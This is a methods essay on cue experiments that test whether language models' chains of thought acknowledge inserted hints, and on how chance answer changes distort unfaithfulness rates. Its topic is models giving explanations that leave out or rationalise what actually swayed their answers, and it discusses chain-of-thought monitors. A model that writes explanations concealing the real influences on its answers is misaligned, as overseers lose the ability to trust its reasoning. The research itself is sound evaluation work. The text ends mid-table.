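# Population-Level Unfaithfulness Rates and Judgments About Individual Language-Model Explanations

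## How cue experiments test explanations, and what they are taken to show

A large language model can give reasons for its answer, but those reasons may have little to do with how it reached the answer. Researchers run cue experiments to find out how often this happens. They add a remark to a question that favors one option ("A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D"), check whether the model switches to that option, and read its reasoning for any sign of the remark. Repeating this over several hundred questions gives a rate, such as the share of changed answers whose reasoning leaves the remark out. Such a rate describes a collection of questions, and judging one explanation takes a good deal more evidence, yet people use these rates, and the labels they are computed from, to call particular explanations unfaithful.

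### Responses, explanations and faithfulness

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs of the same prompt can therefore diverge after a few words and end in different answers. Each run produces a response, which consists of an explanation (the reasoning the model writes out) and a final answer. Experimenters can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same response, though small variations still occur in practice.

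The explanations in cue experiments are mostly chains of thought, intermediate text that a model generates before its final answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) describe how generating these chains improved performance, especially in mathematics, and how developers then strengthened the technique with reinforcement learning that rewards chains ending in correct answers. Researchers call systems trained this way reasoning models. Their chains can run to thousands of tokens, with frequent uses of "wait" and changes of mind, and can read like a transcript of how the model reached its answer. But a model can produce many different chains for the same prompt, and Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that studying only one is inadequate for claims about cause.

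The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the answer. It distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, since a fluent and persuasive explanation can still miss what influenced the output. Checking faithfulness directly would mean comparing the explanation with the model's internal process, but *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) observes that this process may be too complex to determine. Cue experiments avoid part of this difficulty because the experimenter inserts the cue and therefore knows one possible influence on the answer, even without knowing the others.

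### The paired design

A cue, which many papers call a "hint", is text added to a prompt that points to one answer without giving a reason for it. The experimenter asks a question without the cue, then asks it again with the cue. If the answer changes from another option to the cued one, the pair counts as a flip to the cue. The experimenter then reads the explanation given with the cued answer to see whether it acknowledges the cue, which means saying that the cue influenced the answer, not just mentioning it.

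The design goes back to Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman's *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They took tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, and biased the prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority or by arranging the worked examples so that the position of the right answer followed a pattern. As Young summarizes in *Lie to Me* (2026), these features systematically changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them. According to Chua and Evans, models of that generation, including GPT-3.5, instead wrote after-the-fact reasoning for their answers.

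Chua and Evans tested whether reasoning models do better. They used questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects, with seven cues, including a professor's opinion, a black square printed next to one option, and a follow-up message asking "Are you sure?". One question asks which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. QwQ-32b-Preview, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, correctly answers Mississippian without a cue, but answers Hohokam when the prompt says that a Stanford professor favours that option. In one response, it leans towards Mississippian at first, then notes the professor's choice and defers to it. In another, it associates the Hohokam with temple mounds and never mentions the professor.

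A second language model, GPT-4o, judged the flipped responses. Its instructions required a response to describe the cue as what changed the answer; repeating the cue did not count. For the professor cue, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 met this standard in 59% of its flips. DeepSeek V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base, met it in 7%.

R1 flipped on 18.7% of the questions where the cue pointed away from its original answer, or about 19 in every 100. It acknowledged the cue in roughly 11 of those 19 flips but not in the other 8. Acknowledgments could also be mistaken. Only 63% of the responses that credited the professor were flips; in the rest, R1's answer had not moved to the cued option. Chua and Evans's test covers one aspect of faithfulness, and they say that a higher rate does not make reasoning models highly faithful in absolute terms.

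Cue experiments need a run without the cue because counting only the answers that match the cue can be badly misleading. Du and colleagues gave a small reasoning model 100 accounts of personal conduct whose writers were in the wrong by strong community consensus, and added a cue suggesting the opposite. The model gave the answer suggested by the cue in 95% of cases when the cue was present and in 37% when it was absent.

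Later studies keep the paired comparison and vary the rest. Young ran 12 reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of cue, all pointing to a wrong option. Each model answered each question once without a cue, and that one answer served as the comparison for all six. Young treats a cue as having influenced the model if and only if the answer moved to the cued option, and then computes

faithfulness rate = (flips to the cue whose explanation acknowledges the cue) / (all flips to the cue).

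The rate was 69.7% over 10,276 flips. *CRoS* (2026) uses only questions that the model answers correctly without the cue, points the cue at a wrong answer, and makes the questions open-ended so that the model is less likely to guess the cued answer. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a study of medical reasoning, separately counts how often the answer changes, how often it matches the cue, and how often the explanation refers to the cue. Its acknowledgment rate is a share of all explanations, whether or not the answer changed, so it differs from Young's faithfulness rate.

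### Labels from one pair of answers

The comparison that produces a rate also labels each response. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, are the most explicit about this. They gave three small models each multiple-choice question once without a cue, then once per option with a cue to that option. They sorted the responses to the cued questions as follows:

| Label | Answer without the cue | Answer with the cue |
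|---|---|---|
| Motivated | Not the cued option | The cued option |
| Resistant | Not the cued option | Same as without the cue |
| Aligned | The cued option | The cued option |

Mirtaheri and Belkin use the label "motivated" for a flip to the cued option. A few responses fit none of their labels because the answer switches to a different option, which they report is uncommon. They used greedy decoding, with one answer per prompt, so each label is based on two answers.

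Calling a response "motivated" suggests that the cue was the reason for the answer, but the definition depends only on which options the model picked. The stronger reading has some support, because under greedy decoding the model's answer without the cue is nearly fixed, so a flip does show that adding the cue changed the model's greedy answer. The flip doesn't show whether the answer changed because the cue pointed to an option or because the prompt was slightly different. Chua and Evans found that even a neutral opening phrase changed 1% to 4% of answers. A greedy answer is also weak evidence about the randomly sampled responses that many users get.

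Mirtaheri and Belkin then use the labels as ground truth. They train probes, which are classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to tell motivated responses from aligned ones. For comparison, another language model, GPT-5-nano, reads the full explanation and judges whether the first model would probably have answered differently without the cue. In one example, Qwen-3-8B answers A to a science question, switches to B when a metadata tag marks B as correct, and argues for B without mentioning the tag. GPT-5-nano judges the response not motivated, and the evaluation scores this as an error because the response was labeled motivated based on the switch from A to B.

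Other work draws the same inference less formally. Young counts as unfaithful any model that changes its answer after seeing a cue and then offers an unrelated justification. Du and colleagues criticize cue tests for yielding only a "binary, response-level verdict", which is too coarse to assess the separate steps of the reasoning, but do not ask whether one pair of answers can support a verdict on a response.

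In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) point out that an auditor who reads a chain of thought to decide whether to trust an answer needs to know about that explanation, and an average over other explanations is not much help. They show two responses by Llama-3.1-8B to an algebra problem. Without a cue, the model answers E, which is wrong. With a cue to the correct option, B, it produces a clean derivation of B and never mentions the cue. In the caption, they carefully state that the sampled answer differed between the two conditions, which the pair does establish.

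### Four claims that are easy to run together

Someone who reports the result of a cue experiment may be making any of these claims:

- Over many questions, the cue shifts answers towards the option it points to.
- On this question, the cue shifts answers towards that option.
- In this response, the cue brought about the answer.
- This explanation is rationalised: it presents other reasons for an answer which the cue in fact brought about.

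Each needs more evidence than the one before it. A large batch of paired answers is enough to show a shift over many questions, provided the experimenter allows for answers that change by chance. Chua and Evans have good evidence of this sort for the professor cue. R1 flipped on 18.7% of the relevant questions, and changed its answer only 1.3% of the time after the neutral phrase. But this doesn't show whether a professor's opinion affects R1's answer to the temple-mound question, because the cue could work strongly on a minority of questions and do nothing on the others.

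To measure a cue's effect on a particular question, the experimenter has to ask that question many times with and without the cue. Macar and colleagues asked a reasoning model each MMLU question 100 times with a professor's opinion and 100 times without, and kept 40 questions on which the opinion raised the probability of the cued answer by more than ten percentage points. These repeated trials give direct evidence of the cue's effect on each of the 40 questions, which a single pair of answers cannot provide.

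It still does not show where one particular answer came from. Suppose the model answers Hohokam in one run out of ten when nobody mentions a professor, and in seven out of ten when the prompt includes the professor's opinion. The cue clearly affects how the model answers this question, but the model sometimes answers Hohokam without it, so a given Hohokam response from the cued runs might have been the same without the cue. For each of their 40 questions, Macar and colleagues picked by hand one response that gave the cued answer without mentioning the cue, and they call these chains of thought unfaithful. They wanted to trace how a cue's influence builds up over a chain, and an occasional wrong pick among the 40 probably does little harm to that work. But calling any one of the chains unfaithful assumes that the cue led to that chain's answer, which the 200 runs did not measure.

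Finally, a cue can cause an answer without the explanation being rationalised. In the response that openly defers to the professor, the cue may be the only cause of the answer, but the explanation discloses it. Calling an explanation rationalised requires establishing what caused the answer and also interpreting the text, and researchers disagree about the interpretation. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), for example, argues that an explanation that omits the cue may be merely incomplete.

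### A thousand questions with known probabilities

These claims are easier to tell apart when the true probabilities are known, which they never are in a real experiment. Suppose an experimenter adds a cue to a wrong option to each of 1,000 four-option questions. The model's behaviour falls into three groups. The last column gives the cue effect on a question, which is the probability of the cued answer with the cue minus its probability without the cue.

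| Number of questions | Cued option, without the cue | Cued option, with the cue | Cue effect on each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 200 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 100 | 10% | 70% | +60 points |

On the 700 questions, the model never chooses the cued option, whatever the prompt contains. On the 200, it is effectively guessing, and chooses each option 25% of the time with or without the cue. The cue affects only the 100, where it raises the model's rate of choosing the cued option from 10% to 70%. All the model's other answers to those 100 questions are correct, with or without the cue.

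The experimenter cannot see these groups, only the answers to 1,000 questions, each asked once without the cue and once with it. Without the cue, the model picks the cued option about 60 times, 50 by guessing on the 200 questions and 10 on the 100 responsive ones. With the cue, it picks that option about 120 times, 50 by guessing and 70 on the responsive questions. The experimenter therefore sees the share of answers that match the cue rise from 6% to 12%. Each of the 120 or so matching answers given with the cue comes with an explanation, but the experimenter cannot tell which 50 belong to questions where the cue has no effect.

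## Measuring how often the answer changes when no cue is added

The simplest way to measure how unstable a model's answers are is to ask every question twice without a cue. The share of questions on which the two answers differ is the baseline flip rate. A count of changes after a cue means little without this baseline.

### The chance that two runs disagree

Take one question with K options, and let p₁, p₂, …, p_K be the probabilities that a run ends in each option. Two independent runs both end in option 1 with probability p₁ × p₁, both in option 2 with probability p₂ × p₂, and so on. The sum of these squares is the chance that the runs agree, which gives

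chance of disagreement = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K²).

The result is zero if the model always picks the same option. It is highest when all options are equally likely, reaching 75% for four options. Even if the model picks one option 90% of the time and another 10%, two runs differ 18% of the time (1 − 0.81 − 0.01).

Adding a cue to the second run may change its answer probabilities. If the probabilities with the cue are q₁, …, q_K, the chance that the two runs disagree is 1 − (p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + p_Kq_K). If the cue has no effect, the q's equal the p's and the two formulas give the same value.

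In the example of 1,000 questions, suppose that the model gives the same answer every time on the 700 questions where it never picks the cued option. The expected numbers of disagreements are then:

| Number of questions | Two runs without the cue | One run without, one with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 700 (settled) | 0 | 0 |
| 200 (guessing) | 150 | 150 |
| 100 (responsive to the cue) | 18 | 66 |
| All 1,000 | 168 (16.8%) | 216 (21.6%) |

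On the responsive questions, for instance, both runs choose the cued option with probability 0.1 × 0.7 and the correct option with probability 0.9 × 0.3. They therefore agree 34% of the time and disagree on 66 of the 100 questions.

An experimenter with only the right-hand column would see more than a fifth of the answers change and might credit the cue with all of it. But 16.8% of answers change when nobody adds anything, mostly on questions where the model is guessing. (These figures count every change of answer. A flip to the cue is a narrower event, and correcting it for chance requires the same narrower count from the reruns.)

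Two runs per question are enough to estimate the average rate over a large set. With more runs, the experimenter should count disagreements over all pairs of different runs. Plugging the observed shares into the formula underestimates the rate because it also compares each run with itself. This error halves the estimate with two runs and lowers it by a tenth with ten.

A benchmark score can stay the same while many individual answers change, so it can't replace this count. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models each question from MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge, ten times. Llama-3-8B-Instruct at temperature 1.0 scored almost the same on every pass, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, because its gains on some questions cancelled its losses on others. But it gave the same answer at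 least nine times out of ten on only half of the questions. Lowering the temperature to 0.3 raised that share to 79%. For Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, the share stayed between 94% and 98% at every temperature tested.

Those numbers probably understate how often answers would change between runs in a cue experiment. A question passes the test if nine of its ten answers match, even though 9 of the 45 possible pairs of runs then disagree. Most of the tests also cut the output off after three tokens, so the models answered without a chain of thought.

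### Variation at temperature 0

Since sampling causes much of this variation, an obvious remedy is to set the temperature to 0. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how much that helps for two models acting as judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Each judge decided which of two responses to a task was better, for 29 tasks, 50 times per task at temperature 1 and 10 times at temperature 0. The average flip rates were:

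| Judge | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.9% | 7.9% |

"Flip rate" here means the share of runs that depart from the judge's most common verdict on a task. Yagubyan takes the figures at temperature 1 to mean that roughly one verdict in seven changes on a rerun. That is a little low, because the chance that two runs disagree is never smaller than the flip rate and is usually larger. For example, a 90–10 split has a flip rate of 10% and a disagreement rate of 18%.

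The instability was also uneven across tasks, which the averages don't show. At temperature 1, the median task had a flip rate of 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but eight of the 29 tasks exceeded 20% for each judge. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts still varied on seven tasks and split evenly on one of them. Yagubyan suspects the serving system caused this variation, but response order may also have contributed. The protocol shuffled the order of the two responses between trials, so the verdicts of a judge that favors whichever response comes first would also vary.

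Serving systems can cause such changes. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes, fast software chooses the order of addition according to the shape of the computation. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different token scores when it is processed alone and when it is batched with other requests. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) relays an argument from researchers at Thinking Machines Lab that this dependence on the batch explains much of the variation users see, more than any randomness in the chips. The computation may be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but users do not control which batch their request lands in.

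*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test of one fixed prompt on Qwen3-8B under greedy decoding. The model produced the same output when it ran the prompt alone, in a batch of 32 or 128 copies, and in a batch of 128 mixed prompts. In a batch of eight copies, its response diverged from that output at token 58. A test of one prompt can't establish how often this happens.

Such tiny differences matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran each prompt 50 times in batches with other prompts and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step until the outputs diverged. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and noticeable for those in the middle. It grew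 with batch size and was similar across four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters and four kinds of processor.

Fu and colleagues trace the pattern to the softmax function, which turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. The raw scores varied by similar amounts everywhere. With two candidate tokens, the probability of the first is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the difference between their scores. Raising d by 0.1 moves a probability of 50% to about 52.5%, but moves 99% only to about 99.1%. Under greedy decoding, a change in probability affects the output only if it changes which token ranks first, which requires the top tokens to be nearly tied. But a chain of thought with thousands of tokens contains many near-ties, and after one different token the rest of the text can differ too.

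In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times each on eight tasks, at temperature 0 and with a fixed random seed. Accuracy on a task differed by up to 15% between the best and worst runs. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on 99.6% of the logic puzzles but on only 50% of the college mathematics questions. Longer outputs tended to agree less across runs, which is a concern for experiments on chains of thought. When Atil and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on their own processors without the usual speed optimisations, its output was deterministic.

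An experimenter who controls the hardware can therefore remove rerun variation, but the baseline flip rate is then misleading in another way. If option A scores only slightly higher than option B, greedy decoding returns A on every rerun, and the question looks stable. Adding any sentence to the prompt shifts the scores a little, which can put B ahead even if the sentence has nothing to do with B. If the added sentence is a cue to B, the experimenter counts the change as a flip to the cue.

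Deterministic answers change most easily when the two leading options are close. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models on the same multiple-choice questions with the options in rotated orders, always taking the option letter with the highest probability as the answer. It then used only the gap between the two leading options in the original order to predict which answers would change. In the median case, when a question whose answer changed was paired with one whose answer did not, the first had the smaller gap 85% of the time.

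Reordering options is a different intervention from adding a sentence. Yagubyan ran a closer test, giving the judge two prompts that made the same request in different words. The rewording changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Each majority came from 20 runs, so some of the five changes could be due to chance, particularly on tasks where the judge was already close to undecided.

### Reruns and placebo insertions

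A cue experiment thus needs two controls, because a plain rerun cannot detect the effect of simply having more text in the prompt. A placebo insertion can. It is added text of similar length and form to the cue that points to no answer. Each comparison with an uncued run lets in one more source of change:

| Second run | What can make its answer differ from the first |
|---|---|
| No added text (plain rerun) | Sampling and the serving system |
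| Placebo insertion | Sampling, the serving system and the presence of extra text |
| Cue | All of these, and the option the cue points to |

The placebo rate already includes the variation between reruns, so adding the two rates would count that variation twice. If reruns disagreed on 16.8% of questions and placebo runs differed from uncued ones on 19%, the extra text would account for the additional 2.2 points. The experimenter would then compare the cue with the placebo to isolate the effect of pointing to an option. In a fully deterministic setup, the rerun rate is zero, so the baseline has to come entirely from the placebo.

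A placebo controls for more when it closely resembles the cue. For "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D", a reasonable placebo might be "A Stanford professor wrote this question last year", which keeps the professor, the position and roughly the length but drops the recommendation. A string of filler words would be worse because it would miss any effect of mentioning a professor, which could by itself make the model treat the question as harder and reason differently. No sentence is guaranteed to be neutral on every question, so it is safer to use several placebos and check whether they give similar rates.

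Chua and Evans's neutral opening phrase is a control of this type, but one phrase cannot match the form of both a black square beside an option and the follow-up message "Are you sure?"

All the runs should use the same settings and server, preferably with the conditions interleaved. If the uncued runs use a quiet server and the cued runs a busy one, the conditions differ in server load as well as in the cue. Each comparison should also have its own uncued run where the budget allows. Young collected a single uncued answer per question, so one unusual answer affects the comparisons for all six cues.

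### What one wrong answer proves

Relying on a single uncued answer is a bigger problem when researchers use it to select questions. Some experiments take a question the model got wrong, add a cue to the correct answer, and look at the cases where the model now gets it right. These cases don't establish that the model couldn't solve the question and worked backwards from the cue, because it might have answered correctly on another try without the cue.

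Angdembay and colleagues built a set of responses in this way and then checked it. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B mathematics problems at temperature 0.7. When a model failed a problem, they asked again, adding a remark that named the correct answer and said the user thought it was right but wasn't sure. They kept a response if the model switched to that answer and its explanation never mentioned the remark, which left 185 responses from Llama and 70 from Qwen.

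Then they ran the same problems again without the cue. Llama solved 59% of its problems in a single rerun. It failed both of two reruns on only 47 of its 185 problems (25%), and Qwen failed both on only 20 of its 70 (29%). So for most of these problems, the original wrong answer was one of several answers the model could have given.

The selection procedure itself makes this likely. Even if the cue had no effect, a problem would enter the set whenever the model got it wrong on the first run and right on the second. For a problem the model solves half the time, the chance of this is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. For one it solves 5% or 95% of the time, the chance is under 5%. The procedure therefore favors problems the model solves about half the time, for which a single answer reveals least about the model's ability.

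The cue may still have had an effect on the problems in the 59%, for example by raising the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 90%. Similarly, a model that fails two reruns may still be able to solve the problem. If it solves a problem 30% of the time, it will fail three runs out of three about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 34%). The reruns do suggest that some problems are a good deal harder for Llama than others. If every problem had the same 41% chance of failure, Llama would have failed both reruns on about 17% of them, but it failed both on 25%.

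Angdembay and colleagues therefore do not claim that the model could not solve these problems. They also repeated their main analyses on only the problems the model failed in both reruns. One of their results for Llama was how well a classifier trained on these responses carried over to responses that human annotators had called unfaithful. The size of this effect stayed nearly the same, but with only 47 problems it was no longer statistically significant.

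The same caution applies to experiments that keep only questions the model answered correctly, because a model that is guessing on a four-option question answers correctly a quarter of the time.

### Why less accurate models flip more

Baseline instability tends to be higher in models that get more questions wrong. Ok and colleagues measured this across their 41 models and 12 benchmarks. They counted a question as flipping if the model's chosen option, identified by its content rather than its letter, changed under any rotation of the options. The rank correlation between this flip rate and accuracy was −0.95.

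The relation between accuracy and flip rate is partly arithmetic. Each question has only one correct option, so if a model's answer changes across the K rotations, at least one of the K answers must be wrong. The flip rate of a model with accuracy A therefore cannot exceed K(1 − A). With four options and 95% accuracy, at most 20% of questions can flip. Similarly, two plain reruns can disagree only if at least one is wrong, so the disagreement rate is at most 2(1 − A), or 10% for the same model.

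But the relation also holds when accuracy is too low for the limit to apply, which for four options means 75% or less. Ok and colleagues suggest uncertainty as a possible explanation, since a less accurate model has more questions on which two options are nearly level, and these are the ones that flip. The size of the gap between the two options still helped to distinguish flipping questions from those the model got wrong in every order, though less well (70% of pairs instead of 85%). Ok and colleagues leave open whether the uncertainty causes the flips.

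Their flips came from reordering, so the correlation does not directly apply to reruns. However, Atil and colleagues also found that more accurate models tended to be more consistent in reruns at temperature 0 with worked examples in the prompt. Accuracy still cannot replace a measured baseline, because a model can consistently give the same wrong answer. In Pinhanez and colleagues' tests at temperature 0.3, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model was less accurate than the base version of Llama-3-8B (49% against 59%) but far more consistent. It gave the same answer at least nine times in ten on 74% of questions, compared with 53% for Llama.

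A baseline from another study cannot replace this measurement either. Mixtral 8x7B gave a consistent answer to 98% or 99% of questions in those tests, but when Atil and colleagues ran it ten times at temperature 0, it gave the same answer every time on only 7% of college mathematics questions. Their study used different questions, output lengths and servers, and a slightly stricter criterion for consistency.

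Ignoring the baseline can badly distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models respond equally to a cue, which causes about 60 flips per 1,000 four-option questions in each model and is acknowledged in 42 of the explanations for those flips. The stronger model guesses on 50 other questions and the weaker one on 400. When a model guesses, it has an 18.75% chance (0.75 × 0.25) of picking another option without the cue and the cued option with it, even though the cue has no influence. Guessing therefore adds about 9 flips for the stronger model and 75 for the weaker one, and the explanations for these added flips have no influence to acknowledge.

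The stronger model has 69 flips and the weaker has 135, so the weaker one looks almost twice as easily swayed. Its explanations also look far less honest, since each model has 42 acknowledgments, giving a faithfulness rate of 61% for the stronger model and 31% for the weaker. Both gaps come entirely from guessing. Young's comparison of 12 models has no uncued reruns, so it can't show how much of the difference between the models' rates comes from guessing.

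## Separating changes caused by the cue from changes due to chance

A baseline shows how often answers change by chance. To work out how many of the changes after a cue are due to the cue, an experimenter also needs to know which option each changed answer moved to.

### Sorting the changed answers

When an answer changes between a run without the cue and a run with it, the change is not always a flip to the cue. A flip away from the cue leaves the cued option, and a flip to a third option moves between two options that the cue does not name. In the example of 1,000 questions, the expected numbers are:

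| Number of questions | Flips to the cue | Flips away from the cue | Flips to a third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 (settled) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 (guessing) | 37.5 | 37.5 | 75 |
| 100 (responsive to the cue) | 63 | 3 | 0 |
| All 1,000 | 100.5 | 40.5 | 75 |

The cue caused none of the 37.5 flips to the cue on the guessing questions. The experimenter sees only the bottom row, and has to use the other two columns or a set of reruns to estimate how many of the 100.5 flips to the cue are due to chance.

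### Three corrections and what they estimate

There are at least three reasonable things to subtract, and they give different answers:

| Subtracted from the 100.5 flips to the cue | Result | What the result estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Flips to the same option in reruns without the cue (46.5) | 54 | Extra flips to the cued option, compared with a plain rerun |
| Flips away from the cue (40.5) | 60 | Extra answers matching the cue, over all questions |
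| Average flips per third option (75 ÷ 2 = 37.5) | 63 | Extra flips to the cued option, if chance flips spread evenly over the options |

The rerun correction compares two runs of each question, both without the cue, and counts the questions whose answer changes from another option to the one the cue would name. The guessing questions contribute 37.5 such changes and the responsive ones 9 (0.9 × 0.1 × 100), for a total of 46.5. Either run can be treated as the first, so averaging the counts from both orders gives a steadier figure from the same data. A run with a placebo insertion can replace the second run.

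The net change is the number of flips toward the cue minus the number of flips away from it. Calculating it requires no reruns, because the net change also equals the number of answers that match the cue when the cue is present minus the number that match when it is absent. In the example, the net change is 120 − 60 = 60.

A little algebra shows why these two results differ. For one question, let *a* be the probability of the cued answer without the cue and *b* the probability with it. The chance of a flip to the cue is (1 − a)b. The two corrections then give

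rerun correction: (1 − a)b − (1 − a)a = (1 − a)(b − a)

net change: (1 − a)b − a(1 − b) = b − a.

The net change equals the cue's effect on the question. The rerun correction equals that effect multiplied by the chance that the uncued answer was a different option, since an answer already on the cued option cannot flip to it. On about 10 of the 100 responsive questions, the uncued run happens to give the cued option. The cue raises the chance of that option by 60 points on those questions too, but the rerun correction leaves this out, so it is 6 lower than the net change (10 × 0.6). The number of observed flips in excess of chance is therefore 54, while the cue's total effect on the answers is 60.

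Both corrections average zero when the cue has no effect on any question. But the net change can also be close to zero when the cue has strong effects in opposite directions. If a professor's opinion moves the model toward the suggested answer on 50 questions and away from it on 50 others, the effects cancel. The rerun correction would also partly cancel, so a small total does not rule out large effects on particular questions.

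The third-option correction uses flips to the third options to estimate how many flips to the cued option are due to chance. On a four-option question where the uncued answer was A and the cue names D, the third options are B and C. If chance alone moves answers to B and C about as often as to D, the average number of flips per third option estimates the chance flips to D. The method is convenient because it uses only the original pairs of answers. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) used a correction that also assumes chance flips are spread evenly across the options.

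In the example, the third-option correction removes exactly the 37.5 chance flips on the guessing questions, where the assumption is true by construction. It removes none of the 9 flips that a rerun would produce on the responsive questions, because the model only chooses between two options there. Its result is therefore 63, which is 9 more than the rerun correction's 54.

A strong cue also draws answers away from the third options, so the stronger the cue, the lower this method's estimate of chance flips. Suppose the model guesses evenly among four options without the cue, and with it chooses the cued option 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A rerun without the cue would produce a flip to the cued option on 18.75% of such questions, but the estimate from third options would be only 7.5%.

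### How chance flips inflate unfaithfulness rates

Chance flips also distort acknowledgment rates, because nearly all of them count as unfaithful. The example shows by how much.

Suppose the explanations acknowledge the cue for half of the 63 flips on the responsive questions and for none of the 37.5 flips on the guessing questions. The experimenter then finds 31.5 + 37.5 = 69 unacknowledged flips out of 100.5, an unfaithfulness rate of 69%. The rate is 50% on the questions where the cue has any effect.

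The usual correction divides the acknowledged share of flips by the estimated share that the cue caused. The raw acknowledged share is 31.5/100.5, or 31%. Under the third-option correction, the cue caused an estimated 63 of the 100.5 flips, so the corrected acknowledgment rate is 31.5/63, or 50%. The rate is 52.5% using the net change and 58% using the rerun correction. It rises as the estimated number of caused flips falls, because all 31.5 acknowledgments stay in the numerator. If the model acknowledged the cue in 60 of the 63 flips, dividing by the rerun correction's estimate of 54 would give an impossible rate of 111%.

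*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) applies this kind of net-change correction to each question separately. A monitor model reads the chain of thought and flags responses whose answer it attributes to the cue. Among responses that give the cued answer when the cue is present, the score is the share the monitor flags divided by the smallest share that must be due to the cue, capped at 1. For a responsive question in the example, that smallest share is (70 − 10)/70, or 86%, so a monitor that flags 43% of these responses scores 0.5.

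Estimating the cue's effect separately for each question is unreliable when there are only a few runs. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) asks each question four or eight times with a misleading cue, depending on the type of cue, and the same number of times without it. It skips questions with a zero or negative estimated effect because it assumes the cue had no effect on them. But chance can also produce positive estimates. If a model picks the cued option a quarter of the time in both conditions, four runs of each will show a higher count with the cue about 34% of the time. About 68 of the 200 guessing questions in the example would therefore stay in the data as apparent effects of the cue. The positive and negative errors would cancel over all 200 questions, but not once the zero and negative estimates are dropped. The study reduces this problem by reporting only test sets whose overall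 effect exceeds 5%.

Chance flips distort comparisons between cues as well as between models, because they make up a larger share of the flips when the cue is weak. Data from Young allow a rough estimate of the number of chance flips. One of his six cues added no text and only reordered the options so that the target came first. With this cue, 186 of 5,976 runs (3%) flipped to the target, and he left it out of his comparison of acknowledgment rates. The other five cues each had the same number of runs and the same targets. If chance contributed equally to all six, it accounts for at most 186 flips per cue.

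Chance could account for a large share of the 650 flips for the cue claiming that the model had given the target answer in an earlier conversation. Young reports that 35.5% of the explanations for these flips acknowledged the cue. Removing 186 unacknowledged flips would raise that rate to 50%. For the cue presenting the answer as stolen from a database, which had 3,232 flips, the same subtraction would raise the rate only from 79% to 84%. The gap between the two cues would fall from 44 points to about 34. This is only a rough guide, since reordering options disturbs answers differently from adding a sentence. Young's finding that the two cues differ would still hold, but the size of the difference is less certain.

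### Where chance flips land

The third-option correction fails if chance flips favor some options over others, and they probably do. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) compared the errors of Llama and Qwen models with those of students on 3,202 multiple-choice questions. When the models chose a wrong option, it tended to be the one that misled the most students. *ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogical reasoning, found that models that get a question wrong tend to choose the same wrong option. It also found that Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, chose option D about 90% of the time, regardless of the question.

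Neither study reran a model on the same question, so they don't directly show which answers models switch to by chance. But if one wrong option is much more plausible than the others, a model without a stable answer will probably switch to and from that option more often than the others across reruns.

When some wrong options are more tempting than others, an experimenter can choose the cued option at random from among the wrong ones, as Young did. A tempting option is then sometimes the cued one and sometimes a third option, and the differences even out over many questions. But the correct answer is never cued in this design, so whenever the model's first answer is wrong, the correct answer is a third option. If the model switches to it by chance more often than to a typical wrong option, the correction subtracts too much and makes the explanations look more faithful than they are.

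Keeping only questions that the model first answers correctly removes this problem. The cued option and both third options are then wrong, and if the cued option is chosen at random from the three, chance changes are spread evenly among them on average, apart from any effect the cue has on how often the model picks the third options. The open-ended questions in *CRoS* need less correction for chance.

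### When the cue points to the correct answer

The assumption of even spread fails badly when the cue points to the correct answer. The model's answer can change to the cued one only if it was wrong without the cue, and Angdembay and colleagues found that a model that was wrong once will often be right on another try.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, chooses one tempting wrong option 30% of the time, and chooses each of the other two 5% of the time. A cue to the correct answer has no effect on it at all. Over 1,000 such questions, the expected counts are:

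| Quantity | Number |
|---|---|
| Flips to the cued (correct) answer | 240 |
| Flips away from it | 240 |
| Flips to a third option | 65 |
| Third-option correction (240 − 65 ÷ 2) | 207.5 |

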